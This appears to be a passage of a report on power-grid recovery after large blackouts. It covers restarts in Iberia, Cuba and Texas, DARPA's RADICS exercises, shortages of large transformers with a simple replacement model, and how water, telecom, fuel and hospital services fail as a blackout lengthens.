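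Power that was still available also helped recovery. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that an electrical island in upstate New York kept about 5,700 MW of generation running, and operators used it to restore both New York and Ontario. New York City had all its power back after about 29 hours. In Quebec, Hydro-Québec bought electricity from Ontario and New Brunswick and redirected power it would normally have exported.

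The worst European blackout in two decades left 60 million people without power for an average of about ten hours, or roughly 25 million person-days. That is less than 4% of the size of GovAI's cyberattack scenario, and nearly all the difference comes from how quickly the power returned.

### When a rebuilt grid collapses again

Cuba has had far less success, although its grid is much smaller than Spain's. Its recent run of national collapses began in October 2024, when the grid failed again more than once as operators tried to restart it. In July 2026 it collapsed completely three times within about ten days.

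The first of these was on July 6, and most of the country was still dark the next morning (Vasquez, 2026, *Cuba Faces Prolonged Blackout Nearly 24 Hours After National Grid Collapse*). Another collapse followed on July 10. Operators worked for more than 24 hours to restart the system and finished reconnecting it on the morning of July 12 (Jamaica Observer, 2026, *Cuba restores its electrical grid after blackout*). *Cuban National Power Grid Restored After Countrywide Blackout* (Torres, 2026) names only three large generating units, at two plants, that were running when the utility announced the restoration. The grid went down again within days. In August it collapsed completely twice in less than 48 hours (Castillo, 2026, *The Cuban Electric Company Announces Restoration of National Power Grid*).

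A grid that depends on a few large generating units has little margin. If one of four equal units fails, the grid loses a quarter of its supply at once, which is about the most that load shedding can normally offset. Mendoza (2026), in *Power Restoration Efforts Progress After Cuba's Electrical System Collapse*, reports that Cuba's eighth collapse of the year, on September 18, began instead when two 220,000-volt lines from Matanzas failed one after the other. The whole country lost power within minutes. Operators began restarting the grid with small generators, giving priority to essential services.

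A simple calculation shows why slow restarts are so much worse than fast ones. Suppose a rebuild takes T hours, and failures that bring everything down occur at random at a rate of λ per hour. If each failure sends the operators back to the beginning, the average time to finish is

(e^(λT) − 1) / λ

With one such failure every 48 hours on average, a 24-hour rebuild takes about 31 hours and a 72-hour rebuild takes about 167 hours, or a week. Tripling the work therefore makes the wait more than five times as long. These rates are invented, and real operators rarely lose everything, particularly if they keep their islands separate until each is stable. But the calculation suggests that anything that slows a restart, such as flat batteries or missing staff, delays recovery by more than the hours directly lost.

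Reconnecting the grid has also done little to end Cuba's shortages. When the utility announced in September that the grid was connected, that did not mean homes had electricity, as Marquez (2026) points out in *Electrical Grid Restored Across Cuba, Claims UNE*. In July, widespread outages returned about a day after an official restoration, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Cuba Confronts New Wave of Power Outages Following Alleged National Grid "Restoration"*. The grid was connected again but did not have enough generation to serve everyone on it.

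CBS News' *Cuba slowly getting power back after third nationwide blackout in 6 months* (2026) attributes Cuba's energy crisis to a US fuel blockade. The blockade can't be the whole explanation, since the national collapses started in 2024, but it makes Cuba a useful example of restarting a grid when fuel is also short. Spain had fuel, staff and spare plants available when it restarted its grid. A country whose supply chains had failed along with its grid might instead have short periods of power and repeated collapses, as Cuba has.

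### Restarting without a neighbor

Portugal's first hours after the collapse are the closest Europe has come to testing whether a grid can restart alone. Spain received power from France 11 minutes after the collapse and was supplying its first customers within 34 minutes. Portugal, with no neighbor able to send it power, took more than three and a half hours to get one plant running. Once Spain could send it power, Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid in less than six hours. Portugal's own black start succeeded, which suggests it would have recovered without Spain's help, but almost certainly later.

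Without foreign connections, Spain might have struggled more than its restoration times suggest. The plants that couldn't run stably alone eventually joined islands that mostly depended on those connections. If the connections had been down, the islands around the few reliable hydroelectric plants would have had to restore the rest of the grid. In a continental collapse, places with plenty of hydroelectric power would have an advantage, and they might become the starting points for restoring power elsewhere. Regions that depend on gas would need their pipelines to keep working.

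Texas nearly had to restart its grid alone in February 2021, because it has only small direct-current links to other grids. During a severe freeze, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service for more than two days, nearly half of the state's record winter demand, according to FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). Early on February 15, the grid's frequency fell to 59.3 Hz and stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays could have disconnected many of the remaining generators.

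Operators stopped the fall by cutting off customers. American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* reports that the cuts reached 20,000 MW and that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. But the grid stayed energized, so generators that recovered could reconnect to it.

A black start might have gone very badly. Texas had 28 black-start units, all fueled mainly by natural gas, according to the news report *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*. During the storm, 23 of the 28 had an outage, a loss of output or similar trouble, though not necessarily at the same time. The freeze that threatened to bring down the grid was also disabling the plants meant to restart it. The same report describes a total blackout as a worst case that could have lasted weeks.

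After the storm, FERC and its partners studied the state's black-start units and the plants that would start next (FERC, 2024). Companies have also proposed new links to the neighboring grids. FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2022), a progress report on the recommendations, lists 2,000 MW to the eastern network and 1,500 MW to the western one. Together the links equal only about 5% of the state's record winter demand, but they could be much more useful in a restart than their size suggests. Morocco supplied Spain with just 100 MW, which was enough to support an electrical island. The links would need suitable equipment, because older direct-current converters can't send power into a dead grid.

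### Practicing a restart under cyberattack

No one has had to restart several utilities without phones or the internet after a cyberattack, according to the trade publication T&D World. DARPA created the Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS) program in 2016 to prepare for such a restart. Its goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider. If power returned at an even pace over those seven days, a blackout affecting 100 million people would add up to 350 million person-days without power, as many as in the mildest variant of the Lloyd's attack scenario.

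The program built a small working grid on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island, and held seven exercises. Staff from real utilities tried to bring power to a "critical asset" while a team of hackers attacked them. The November 2018 exercise had 18 substations, two mock utilities and two power sources that the participants had to synchronize. In the scenario Defense One (2018) describes, power had been out across the country for weeks, and the only way to supply the critical asset was to route electricity, substation by substation, from the one utility still operating.

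Partway through that week, an attack opened the breakers at all seven of the grid's low-voltage substations. Stan McHann, a grid software developer who was in the command center, said all they could do was "start from scratch" (Newman 2018, Wired). An attacker who is still inside the system can therefore undo a restart at any stage. This is worse than the random failures in the calculation above because the attacker can wait until the work is nearly done.

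By the final exercise, in October 2020, the test had grown to three utilities that had to work out how to supply one another. Volunteers from utilities and the National Guard operated the tools themselves instead of relying on the researchers, as in earlier exercises. DARPA reports that the tools could detect threats on the grid, and utilities now use a commercial product from the program to detect intrusions on wireless networks. But DARPA's account doesn't include a figure for how much faster the tools made a restart. Restarting a few substations on an island, with experts standing by, is also much easier than restarting the thousands in a large network.

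If operators lost their control software, they would have to model tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand to work out where power would flow as they reconnected it. DARPA says this takes weeks, although it also mentions several days. As part of the program, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed software called SUGAR that does the work in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. It could be important in a recovery, but operators would still have to give it accurate information about what was connected.

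Getting that information from infected equipment was still hard when RADICS ended. Grid devices had no built-in way for investigators to extract and preserve evidence of an intrusion, and removing a device from the grid to examine it was difficult. A team led by SRI International, a research institute, was designing a physical port that would let authorized staff check a device's memory on site.

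## Replacing large transformers

Operators can only restart equipment that still works. If a large transformer has burned out and its owner has no suitable spare, the owner has to order a new one. Recent estimates of the wait range from about two years to more than four. These figures are a poor guide to how long a blackout would last, because much of the wait is spent in a queue behind other customers, and a grid can serve many people with some of its transformers missing.

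### Power plants and substations

The two main types of large power transformer are generator step-up transformers, which connect power plants to long-distance lines, and substation transformers, which link those lines to one another and to local networks.

Losing a step-up transformer cuts off the generator behind it, even if the generator still works. Other plants can cover the loss if the region has spare capacity. Losing a substation transformer can leave a district short of power while plants elsewhere sit idle. However, big substations usually have several transformers, and operators can often send power by another route. Step-up transformers are harder to replace from a shared stock because each has to match its generator's voltage and the connections at the plant.

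### Why they take so long to build

Engineers design most large transformers for a particular site. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) puts the average at about 1.3 units per design, so manufacturers can't build up a stock to sell from.

A large transformer's core is a stack of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals make the steel easy to magnetize in one direction and reduce the energy lost as heat. Only one mill in the United States makes this steel, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Workers wind insulated copper into coils largely by hand because a flaw in a single turn can cause a short circuit. They fit the coils around the core, dry the insulation in a vacuum oven and fill the tank with oil. Engineers then test the transformer at voltages well above normal,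 including pulses that imitate lightning. If it fails, workers may have to take it apart and rewind a coil.

Some transformer parts also have long waits. Bushings, the insulated posts that carry current through the tank wall, have lead times of two years, according to Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*.

A finished transformer can weigh 400 tons. Crews drain the oil before moving it, and a photograph in Kappenman's 2010 study shows one with its bushings and cooling radiators also removed. It travels by ship or on a Schnabel car, a railcar with many axles that carries the load slung between its two halves. A road trailer usually covers the last few miles, after engineers check that the bridges can bear the weight. At the site, crews refit the parts, refill the tank and test everything again. All of this would be slower in a long outage,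 when railways and ports would also be short of power.

### Lead times up to 2026

In 2019, US utilities could get distribution transformers, the small units that serve streets and buildings, in three to six months. By 2024 the wait was one to two years or longer, according to US Energy Department figures reported in Kizhakedath's *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (2026). The department puts the wait for large substation and power-plant units at about three to four years. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by NIAC, a council that advises the US president, gives two to four years for transformers in general, up from months in 2020. One American factory disclosed a five-year wait.

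The consultancy Wood Mackenzie publishes averages, which are lower.

| Period | Average lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 50 weeks, all transformers | Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* |
| Early 2022 | About 78 weeks, power transformers | Wood Mackenzie |
| Late 2023 | 127 weeks, power transformers | Wood Mackenzie |
| Early 2025 | 138 weeks, power transformers | Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025) |
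| Mid-2025 | 128 weeks, power transformers; 143 weeks, step-up units | Wood Mackenzie |

Articles from 2026 often quote lead times of 128 and 144 weeks as current, but both come from Wood Mackenzie's mid-2025 survey. POWER Magazine gives 144 weeks for step-up units, while Wood Mackenzie's summary gives 143.

The other common figure for 2026, up to four years, is harder to trace. pv magazine (2026) attributes it to analysts at the accounting firm PwC, via a Reuters Events report. Transformers Magazine's *US transformer shortage deepens* cites the same report, but attributes the figure to unnamed industry sources and mentions PwC only on shortages of raw materials. The figure is believable, since an official at the manufacturer Hitachi Energy gave Utility Dive an even longer range, three to six years for transmission-scale units. The averages and the longest waits are probably both right, since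 the most specialized machines take the longest.

### The Johns Hopkins forecast

A Johns Hopkins University study published in November 2026 projects that the shortage will get worse. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) estimates how much equipment the United States will need each year to 2030 and how much the available copper, steel and other materials would allow. If electricity demand grows quickly, transformer supply in 2030 would fall 14.5% short. If supplies of materials from less predictable trading partners also drop by 70%, the gap would reach 25%. Data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the whole equipment shortfall, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026).

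The model shows no shortage in 2025 or 2026, when buyers were already waiting years. Yao and Dvorkin used materials as a stand-in for manufacturing capacity because factories keep their production data private. The mismatch suggests that today's queue comes mostly from a lack of factory space, skilled workers and finished parts rather than metal. Their transformer forecast for the next few years may also be too optimistic, because the model allocates scarce materials to transformers first.

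In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, Trapnell (2026) quotes Dvorkin as saying that transformer lead times have quadrupled since 2022, to more than two years. That implies a lead time of about six months in 2022, but in Wood Mackenzie's figures, power transformers already took about a year and a half early that year. The six-month figure probably describes smaller units.

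### New factories and the August 2026 order

Manufacturers are expanding slowly. In September 2026 Hitachi Energy announced a $528 million factory in Mississippi that will begin production in 2029 (Kowalski, 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). It will make transformers of 10 to 160 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a measure of how much power a unit can carry, for voltages up to 230,000 volts (Walton, 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). The largest transformers on the American grid are several times bigger and work at up to 765,000 volts, so the factory would help replace them only indirectly, by taking smaller orders off other production lines.

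For now, the United States depends on foreign factories for power transformers. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would make up 80% of the country's supply in 2025, according to Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?*.

On August 26, 2026, Executive Order 14420 declared foreign supply of some grid equipment a national security risk. It lets the government block purchases, imports or installations when it judges the foreign company behind the equipment to be an unacceptable risk. Kizhakedath reports Wood Mackenzie's estimate that the order could affect suppliers in 24 countries, although nearly all the imports in question come from China. Wood Mackenzie already expected supplies of power transformers to fall 15% short in 2026.

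American utilities had largely avoided Chinese suppliers before the order, so Wood Mackenzie expects it to affect data centers more. Data centers may now compete with utilities for transformers from other countries. But the order could keep out equipment with hidden remote access, which would matter a great deal if a cyberattack caused the collapse. A president could presumably relax the order in an emergency, but factories that had lost their American customers might already have sold their production slots to others.

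### Peacetime queues and emergency production

The lead time for a large transformer includes the wait for a place on the production line and the time to build and deliver the machine. After a disaster, governments and manufacturers could move replacements to the front of the line, which would remove most of the wait. Lead times from 2020 and 2021, before the queue grew so long, give a rough idea of how long building and delivery take. A year from order to delivery seems a reasonable guess for an emergency unit, or less if the factory already has the design and the parts.

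Raising the number of transformers that factories finish each month would be much harder. Factories could add shifts and put off other work, but new coil winders need long training and a test hall can handle only a limited number of units. Moving the damaged region's orders forward would also delay deliveries to other customers.

The Defense Production Act lets the US government require American companies to fill priority orders first, but gives it no such power over manufacturers in South Korea or Germany. Those manufacturers would probably still help after a disaster confined to North America, but if a solar storm damaged grids on several continents, governments would be competing for the same transformers.

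### Diverting units from data centers

Data centers are an obvious source of transformers because they have ordered so many. Some of these are the right size and voltage to replace a unit at a city substation, but few could replace a step-up transformer or the very large units that connect the highest-voltage lines.

Taking over another buyer's place in the production line might work better than taking a finished transformer. If the factory has not started winding the coils, it could use the slot, the steel and some of the parts to build the transformer the grid needs.

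Switching off data centers may be even quicker than moving their transformers. A substation that normally supplies a large data center could then supply nearby homes, if the local lines can carry the power. This would free some capacity on the first day, but only in places that have data centers.

### Spares, sharing and a national reserve

Many utilities keep a few spare transformers for ordinary breakdowns, and some keep none. The US Government Accountability Office's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023) found that utilities regard supply constraints as the most pressing obstacle to having enough transformers. It also discusses the cost of buying them. A spare costs millions of dollars and may sit unused for decades.

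Utilities can spread the cost of spare transformers by sharing them. Since 2006, the American industry's Spare Transformer Equipment Program has required its members to sell spares to one another after a terrorist attack that leads the president to declare an emergency. A solar storm would not meet that condition, and lawyers could dispute whether an attack by an AI system would if nobody had directed it. Grid Assurance, a company formed later, stores equipment for subscribing utilities and also covers natural disasters.

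The spares still have to fit, so Kappenman doubted that sharing could work from New England to Pennsylvania. Engineers can sometimes use an imperfect match, such as a smaller unit that delivers less power. Counting every spare in the country would overstate the number that crews could use.

There is a good case for a publicly funded national reserve of transformers, because the public would get most of the benefit. A utility buys spares to protect its own customers from likely failures, and has little reason to pay for a rare disaster that would hit many utilities at once. The Energy Department told Congress in 2017 that it preferred to rely on the industry's own programs. That position was easier to defend when a replacement took about a year. But building a reserve now would be awkward, because each transformer the government ordered for storage would take a production slot from a utility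 that needs one today. A reserve of bushings, core steel and other parts with long delivery times might use fewer slots. Tuddenham reports that the Johns Hopkins researchers also recommend more standard designs, so that one transformer can replace another.

Mobile transformers solve part of the transport problem. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners trucked three single-phase units from St. Louis to Houston and had them supplying power in less than a week. Together the three units did the work of one much heavier transformer. Few such units exist, and they come in only a few voltage combinations, but they could keep a critical substation working for months or years while a factory built the permanent replacement.

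### Running a damaged grid

Grids have to meet the year's highest demand, but average demand is far lower, often little more than half the peak. If the damage were evenly spread, a region that had lost a fifth of its transformer capacity could therefore serve everyone for much of the year, but it would need to ration power on the hottest and coldest days.

Operators can also run the surviving transformers above their rated capacity. This ages the insulation faster, and a unit that fails from overloading worsens the shortage. Sensors that track a transformer's temperature let operators load it more heavily in cool weather. Yao and Dvorkin assume that this technique, called dynamic transformer rating, would cut the need for new transformers by 10%, which reduces their projected 2030 gap from 14.5% to 5%.

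### A model of replacement

The time to replace every destroyed transformer is roughly

T = L + (D − S) / P

D is the number of units destroyed and S is the number of usable spares. P is the number of suitable new units that arrive each month, and L is the time in months before the first of them arrives. If the grid can do without R of its transformers and still give nearly everyone power most of the time, service returns sooner, after

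T_service = L + (D − S − R) / P

If D − S − R is zero or less, service does not have to wait for new transformers at all.

Suppose S is 15, P is 5, L is 12 months and R is 50, and crews install the spares within two months. These numbers are invented. The two values of D, 20 and 300, cover much of the disputed range, because 20 is within EPRI's estimates for one nuclear burst and 300 is close to Kappenman's figure for an extreme solar storm.

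| Case | Service, D = 20 | Last unit, D = 20 | Service, D = 300 | Last unit, D = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories working, P = 5 | After the restart | 13 months | 59 months | 69 months |
| Large international effort, P = 20 | After the restart | 12 months | 24 months | 26 months |
| US factories idle, imports continue, P = 4 | After the restart | 13 months | 71 months | 83 months |
| All production stopped for six months, then P = 5 | After the restart | 19 months | 65 months | 75 months |

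If 20 scattered transformers were destroyed, a large grid could serve nearly everyone within days. If all 20 supplied the same city, R would be close to zero there, because distant spare capacity would be of little use. Spare transformers would restore most of the capacity in about two months, but the city might ration power for a year while waiting for the last five.

With 300 destroyed, the spares hardly matter and the recovery time depends on P. The 59 months in the first row are the time until service is close to normal everywhere. Many areas would have power from the start, and others would get it for part of each day. The National Academies workshop described earlier gave 4 to 10 years for full recovery from damage on this scale. In the model, with the same spares and the same first year, recovery in 4 years requires about 8 new transformers a month, and recovery in 10 years requires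 about 2.6. Four years would be plausible if the United States received no special help, but ten years seems too pessimistic unless factories were badly disrupted.

In the model, a modest reserve would help most when D is small. Five more usable spares would cut the wait for the last unit from 13 months to two when D is 20, but only from 69 months to 68 when D is 300.

The third row assumes that a national blackout stops every American factory while imports, which make up 80% of supply, continue. If the collapse were global, or if it stopped the few mills and workshops that supply every transformer factory, production could stop everywhere, as in the last row. A factory with electricity but no core steel or bushings could finish only the transformers for which it already had the parts.

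Transformer factories would probably be without power for less than six months. They use very little electricity compared with a city, so operators could supply them and their suppliers early in a restart. But operators would have to know which suppliers mattered, including obscure ones in other countries, and get workers, fuel and transport to all of them. Vacuum ovens and test equipment also need a steady supply, so a few hours of power a day might not be enough. If the factories stayed idle for much longer than six months, each extra month would add a month to the delay, and the shortage of transformers would make it harder to build more.

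### The nine-substation claim

In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported that, according to federal regulators, losing nine of the United States' roughly 55,000 transmission substations on a hot summer day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout. It also quoted an internal memo's claim that destroying nine substations and one transformer manufacturer would shut down the whole grid for at least 18 months. People have repeated the claim ever since, often without mentioning the manufacturer. The regulators never published the study, so outsiders can't check its assumptions.

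A collapse of that size is conceivable. The country has three main networks that fail separately, so the attackers would have to bring down each one by disabling only a few substations. But some substations carry far more power than others, and the main phase of the 2003 blackout began with the loss of a single line. Load shedding might stop the cascade in one or more of the networks. A simulation in which all three fail on the worst day of the year shows only that such a collapse is possible.

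The claim that the blackout would last 18 months is much harder to defend. Suppose each of the nine substations had five large transformers, and the attackers ruined all 45. With the same spares and production as before, the last replacement would arrive after 12 + (45 − 15) / 5, or 18 months. The numbers are invented, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the original figure could have come from a similar calculation. Eighteen months is a reasonable estimate of the time needed to rebuild nine substations, but a national blackout would last that long only if tens of thousands of undamaged substations and nearly all the country's power plants also stayed out of service until the work was done.

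Operators would restart the grid in islands, as Spain and Portugal did, and leave out the wrecked substations rather than wait for replacement transformers. Less power could move between regions, so some places would have rolling blackouts for months, particularly in summer. Many others have enough generation nearby to manage without the missing connections.

An attack in California gives this view some support. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation there. The utility avoided a major blackout by sending power along other routes, and it had the site working again in 27 days because it could repair the transformers instead of replacing them. The support is limited because routing power around one substation is much easier than routing it around nine important ones, and explosives would do worse damage than rifles.

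Losing nine substations might be enough to cause a national blackout lasting days and regional shortages lasting a year or more. Losing an American transformer manufacturer as well would not change this much, since most of the country's large transformers come from abroad. For the whole country to stay dark for 18 months, something would also have to keep preventing the grid from restarting.

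## Water, fuel, communications and nuclear plants without grid power

A city waiting for transformers could ration power for a year and still function if it kept its water, phones and fuel. In a complete blackout, those services run on batteries and generators, most of which last between a few minutes and a week without refueling. Most of the services survive if power returns within a day. After that they fail one after another, including some that the crews restarting the grid need.

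### Two studies of a long blackout

The most detailed study, *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010), examined for the German parliament what would happen if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. People usually date it to 2011 because *A large-scale and prolonged power blackout* (2011), from parliament's technology assessment office (TAB), announced a public discussion of the results for that May.

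Petermann and colleagues examined each service in turn and concluded that after a few days, nobody could guarantee vital supplies throughout the affected area, and that by the end of the first week medical care would largely have broken down. They thought the authorities could only lessen the catastrophe, even with all the help available.

They acknowledged that hardly anyone had modeled what a long outage does to water systems, and that they did not know how much emergency equipment the phone companies had. They also considered the common assumption that people would panic or become apathetic largely questionable, because there was so little research on the subject. They allowed that the probability of such a blackout might be minimal. A German government risk analysis of January 2025, which Euronews (2025) quotes, called the country's grid one of the safest in the world, though this affects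 only how likely a long blackout is and not how serious its consequences would be.

In the United States, NIAC's 2018 study *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* considered a larger event, lasting weeks or months and affecting tens of millions of people across several states. The council concluded that such an outage would overwhelm existing national plans and resources. It recommended clearer rules on who would be in charge, and "community enclaves" where people could find several essential services in one place. The council did not simulate an outage, and it called for regional exercises because nobody knew how failures would spread from one service to another. The study is therefore better evidence about the state of planning than about how long any service would last.

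Newer sources fill some of the gaps in the German timeline. *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025) is a report by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and Comms Council UK (2026) is a trade body's summary of Ofcom's guidance. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* covers Portuguese phone masts, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notice *Long-Term Cooling and Unattended Water Makeup of Spent Fuel Pools* (2025) covers nuclear plants.

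| Time without power | What stops or runs out | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Most filling stations, electric trains, home phones | Petermann and colleagues |
| Under 1 hour | About 80% of UK phone masts | *Mobile RAN power resilience* |
| A few hours | Stored water and backup power at many German waterworks | Petermann and colleagues |
| 2–8 hours | Batteries at Portuguese phone masts | INESC TEC |
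| About 4 hours | UK street cabinets for fixed lines, if they follow the guidance | Comms Council UK |
| 1 day | Most doctors' offices and pharmacies, some dialysis centers and nursing homes | Petermann and colleagues |
| 2–3 days | The German federal government's own networks | Petermann and colleagues |
| 5 days | Core sites of UK phone networks, if they follow the guidance | Comms Council UK |
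| About 7 days | Most medical care in the blacked-out region | Petermann and colleagues |
| 7 days or more | Generator fuel stored at US nuclear plants | NRC |

### Phones and the internet

A phone call needs power at the customer's end, at a mast or street cabinet, and at the core sites that route it. Operators can protect a few core sites well, but equipping thousands of masts is expensive. Ofcom's guidance doesn't set a fixed number of hours that backup power at masts must last, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Only about 5% of British masts have backup for six hours.

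Emergency calls are more likely than ordinary ones to work in a power cut because a phone that has lost its own network can make them on any other. Ofcom estimates that about two-thirds of people could still call for help in an outage of up to an hour. Keeping emergency calls available to almost everyone for four hours would cost about £1 billion. That is near the low end of an earlier estimate of £0.9 billion to £1.8 billion for a single hour of backup across all four networks, partly because emergency calls need only one working network in each place.

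About 90% of British power cuts last between three minutes and three hours, so four hours of backup power for mobile networks is a sensible target for ordinary faults. It would help much less in a grid collapse. In the 2025 blackout, half of Spain's demand was still without power after ten hours. Spain plans a similar backup rule, according to Engadget's *Spain will require carriers to keep mobile networks live during power outages*, and Ara reports that it will eventually cover 75% of the population. Switzerland has considered requiring up to 72 hours of backup.

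Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from people's phones to track how many in Portugal had no mobile service at all during that blackout. The share rose from under 0.1% to over 10% within two hours, and to more than a third by the evening. Home internet had failed too, so people switched to the mobile networks just as operators were turning off 5G equipment to save their backup batteries.

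Outages varied widely between operators. MEO had deep battery reserves, and at the worst point just over 16% of its customers had no service. Vodafone's figure peaked at almost 70%, eight hours after the collapse. At DIGI, a newer network, more than 90% of customers lost service within four hours. It took over a day to recover, well after Portugal's transmission grid was working again, and Kehoe suspects that its central equipment failed. Better batteries clearly help, but a network whose central equipment has failed may stay down after power returns.

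Data centers can run on backup power for longer than mobile phone masts, but they are of little use to customers who have no connection. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how substation failures affect the internet, assumes that data centers have at least 12 hours of backup power. Eight operators kept their data centers in Spain and Portugal running through the 2025 blackout, yet traffic at four major internet exchanges there fell by 33% to 70%.

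Emergency services have their own radio networks, but these don't necessarily last longer. Germany's older analog relay stations had four to eight hours of emergency power, while the digital system replacing them had two. Petermann and colleagues expected battery-powered radios to become one of the main ways to reach the public, because broadcasters are better prepared than phone companies.

### From the waterworks to the sewer

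Water systems need electricity at nearly every stage. Pumps lift water from a well, river or lake. Treatment plants usually clear river water with a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together, then filter and disinfect it, often with chlorine. More pumps push the clean water into pipes and up to towers or hilltop reservoirs, whose height keeps up the pressure. In a blackout, districts that water can reach by running downhill all the way still get some, but higher districts get none.

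Once the pumps stop, the stored water lasts

t = V / (U + L)

How long stored water lasts depends on how much people use and how much leaks from the pipes. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people that normally draws 30,000 cubic meters a day, 15,000 cubic meters in storage would last half a day. If everyone cut back to 50 liters a day each, total use would fall to 5,000 cubic meters a day. But if another 4,500 cubic meters leaked away each day, the storage would still last only about a day and a half. Because the pipes keep leaking, asking people to save water gains less time than one might expect.

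Leaks slow down as water pressure falls, but low pressure can also let contaminated water seep into the pipes from the surrounding soil, as the US Environmental Protection Agency warns in its guide for utilities (EPA (2016)). Even after the pumps have power again, utilities have to flush and test the pipes before the water is safe. Until then, people may need to boil their water, which is difficult without electricity.

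A waterworks with a generator and fuel can keep supplying water, though less than usual and perhaps of lower quality. People can disinfect this water at home. Germany also has about 5,200 emergency wells, roughly one for every 16,000 residents. Petermann and colleagues doubted that such measures could last, because there are too few generators.

Treatment chemicals usually run out later than fuel. At a typical dose of 2 grams per cubic meter, the town in the example would use 60 kilograms of chlorine a day at normal demand, so a tonne would last more than two weeks. Making chlorine by passing electricity through salt water takes about 2.5 megawatt-hours per tonne, so the town's daily supply would need about 150 kilowatt-hours, roughly what five American homes use in a day. Operators could easily spare that much energy early in a restart, but the chlorine plant would need steady power, and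 someone would have to deliver the chlorine.

Sewage can escape even where the treatment plant has power. German treatment plants usually have generators that can run them at full load, but the pumps that lift sewage on its way there often have none. When these pumps stop, sewage can back up into homes or spill into rivers (EPA, 2023). People also flush less water, which makes the sewage more concentrated and can block the pipes.

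If a sewage treatment plant's generators fail or run out of fuel, its operators have to release untreated sewage into a river that may supply drinking water to towns downstream. Unsafe water is one way a long blackout could kill people.

### Hospitals

Hospitals keep working longer than most of the health system, so the pressure on them grows as dialysis centers and nursing homes close and their patients move to hospitals. Normal emergency plans call for sending patients home, but in a blackout hospitals can release only those who can look after themselves. Petermann and colleagues expected shortages of insulin, blood and dialysis fluid during the first week. They gave no single figure for how long hospital generators would last, which would vary by hospital.

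The hours a diesel generator can run on its stored fuel are roughly

t = V / (0.27 · P)

A generator typically uses about 0.27 liters of fuel per kilowatt-hour. *Portugal* (2026), by the Portuguese news agency Lusa, describes a draft report in which a parliamentary working group recommended at least 72 hours of backup for the most critical facilities and 24 for others. The group also wanted to raise the country's 500-liter limit on fuel storage. A 100-kilowatt generator would burn that much in about 18 hours. With 3,000 liters, which the draft says other European countries allow, it would run for more than four and a half days.

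Besides fuel, generators need oil, filters and repairs, and many standby units rarely run for more than a few hours at a time. At an illustrative average of one breakdown per 1,500 hours of running, about one in five would fail within two weeks of continuous running, even with unlimited diesel.

### The fuel loop

Most generators burn diesel, and getting more of it requires electricity. Refineries need power to make diesel, pipelines to move it, and filling stations to pump it. Dispatchers need phones to send trucks to the right places. If the generators at any of these sites run out of fuel, less diesel reaches the other generators.

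A computer or communications failure can interrupt fuel supplies even when the power is on. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for about five days after criminals attacked its business computers.

Delivering fuel by truck uses little of it. A tanker carrying 30,000 liters burns about 70 liters, or 0.2% of its load, on a 200-kilometer round trip. Germany also keeps large oil reserves by law, so refineries could stand idle for a while without exhausting the supply. Much of that fuel is in tanks above ground, and crews could fill trucks and rail cars by gravity. Petermann and colleagues concluded that the hard part would be coordination. Officials without working phones would have to work out who needed fuel and who was responsible for sending it, and then find enough trucks.

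The number of trucks depends heavily on the size of the customers' tanks:

trucks = N / (k · t)

The number of fuel trucks a region needs depends on how many sites it has, how many deliveries a truck makes in a day and how many days each site's fuel lasts. Suppose 1,000 sites run 100-kilowatt generators and each truck makes six deliveries a day. With 500-liter tanks, the region needs about 216 trucks. With 3,000-liter tanks it needs 36, although the sites burn the same amount of fuel. Larger tanks therefore let sites run longer between deliveries, and the region needs fewer trucks and drivers and has far fewer deliveries to arrange.

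The Portuguese working group asked for tested procedures for refueling generators at critical sites and a review of the country's emergency network of filling stations. Petermann and colleagues suggested giving selected stations their own generators and reserving those stations mainly for emergency services.

### Why a long blackout is harder to end

These failures make the grid itself harder to restart. Once the substation batteries run out, the crews visiting each site need fuel for their trucks and working phones. Steam power plants also need purified water for their boilers. After a few days, some workers will miss work to find food and water for their families.

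Gas-fired power plants and the sites that supply their gas also depend on each other. FERC found that during the Texas freeze of 2021, the emergency power cuts that saved the grid also cut electricity to some gas production and processing sites. Few of those sites were on utilities' lists of critical customers to protect from cuts. Less gas then reached the power plants. Frozen equipment reduced the gas supply more than the power cuts did, but the cuts worsened the shortage while operators were trying to manage it.

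heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that distribution companies and large customers had trouble communicating during the 2025 restart, even though it was short enough to avoid most of these problems. A blackout of several days would also test phone core sites and fuel deliveries. Operators would have fewer resources each day, and hospitals, waterworks and nuclear plants would compete with repair crews for the same diesel.

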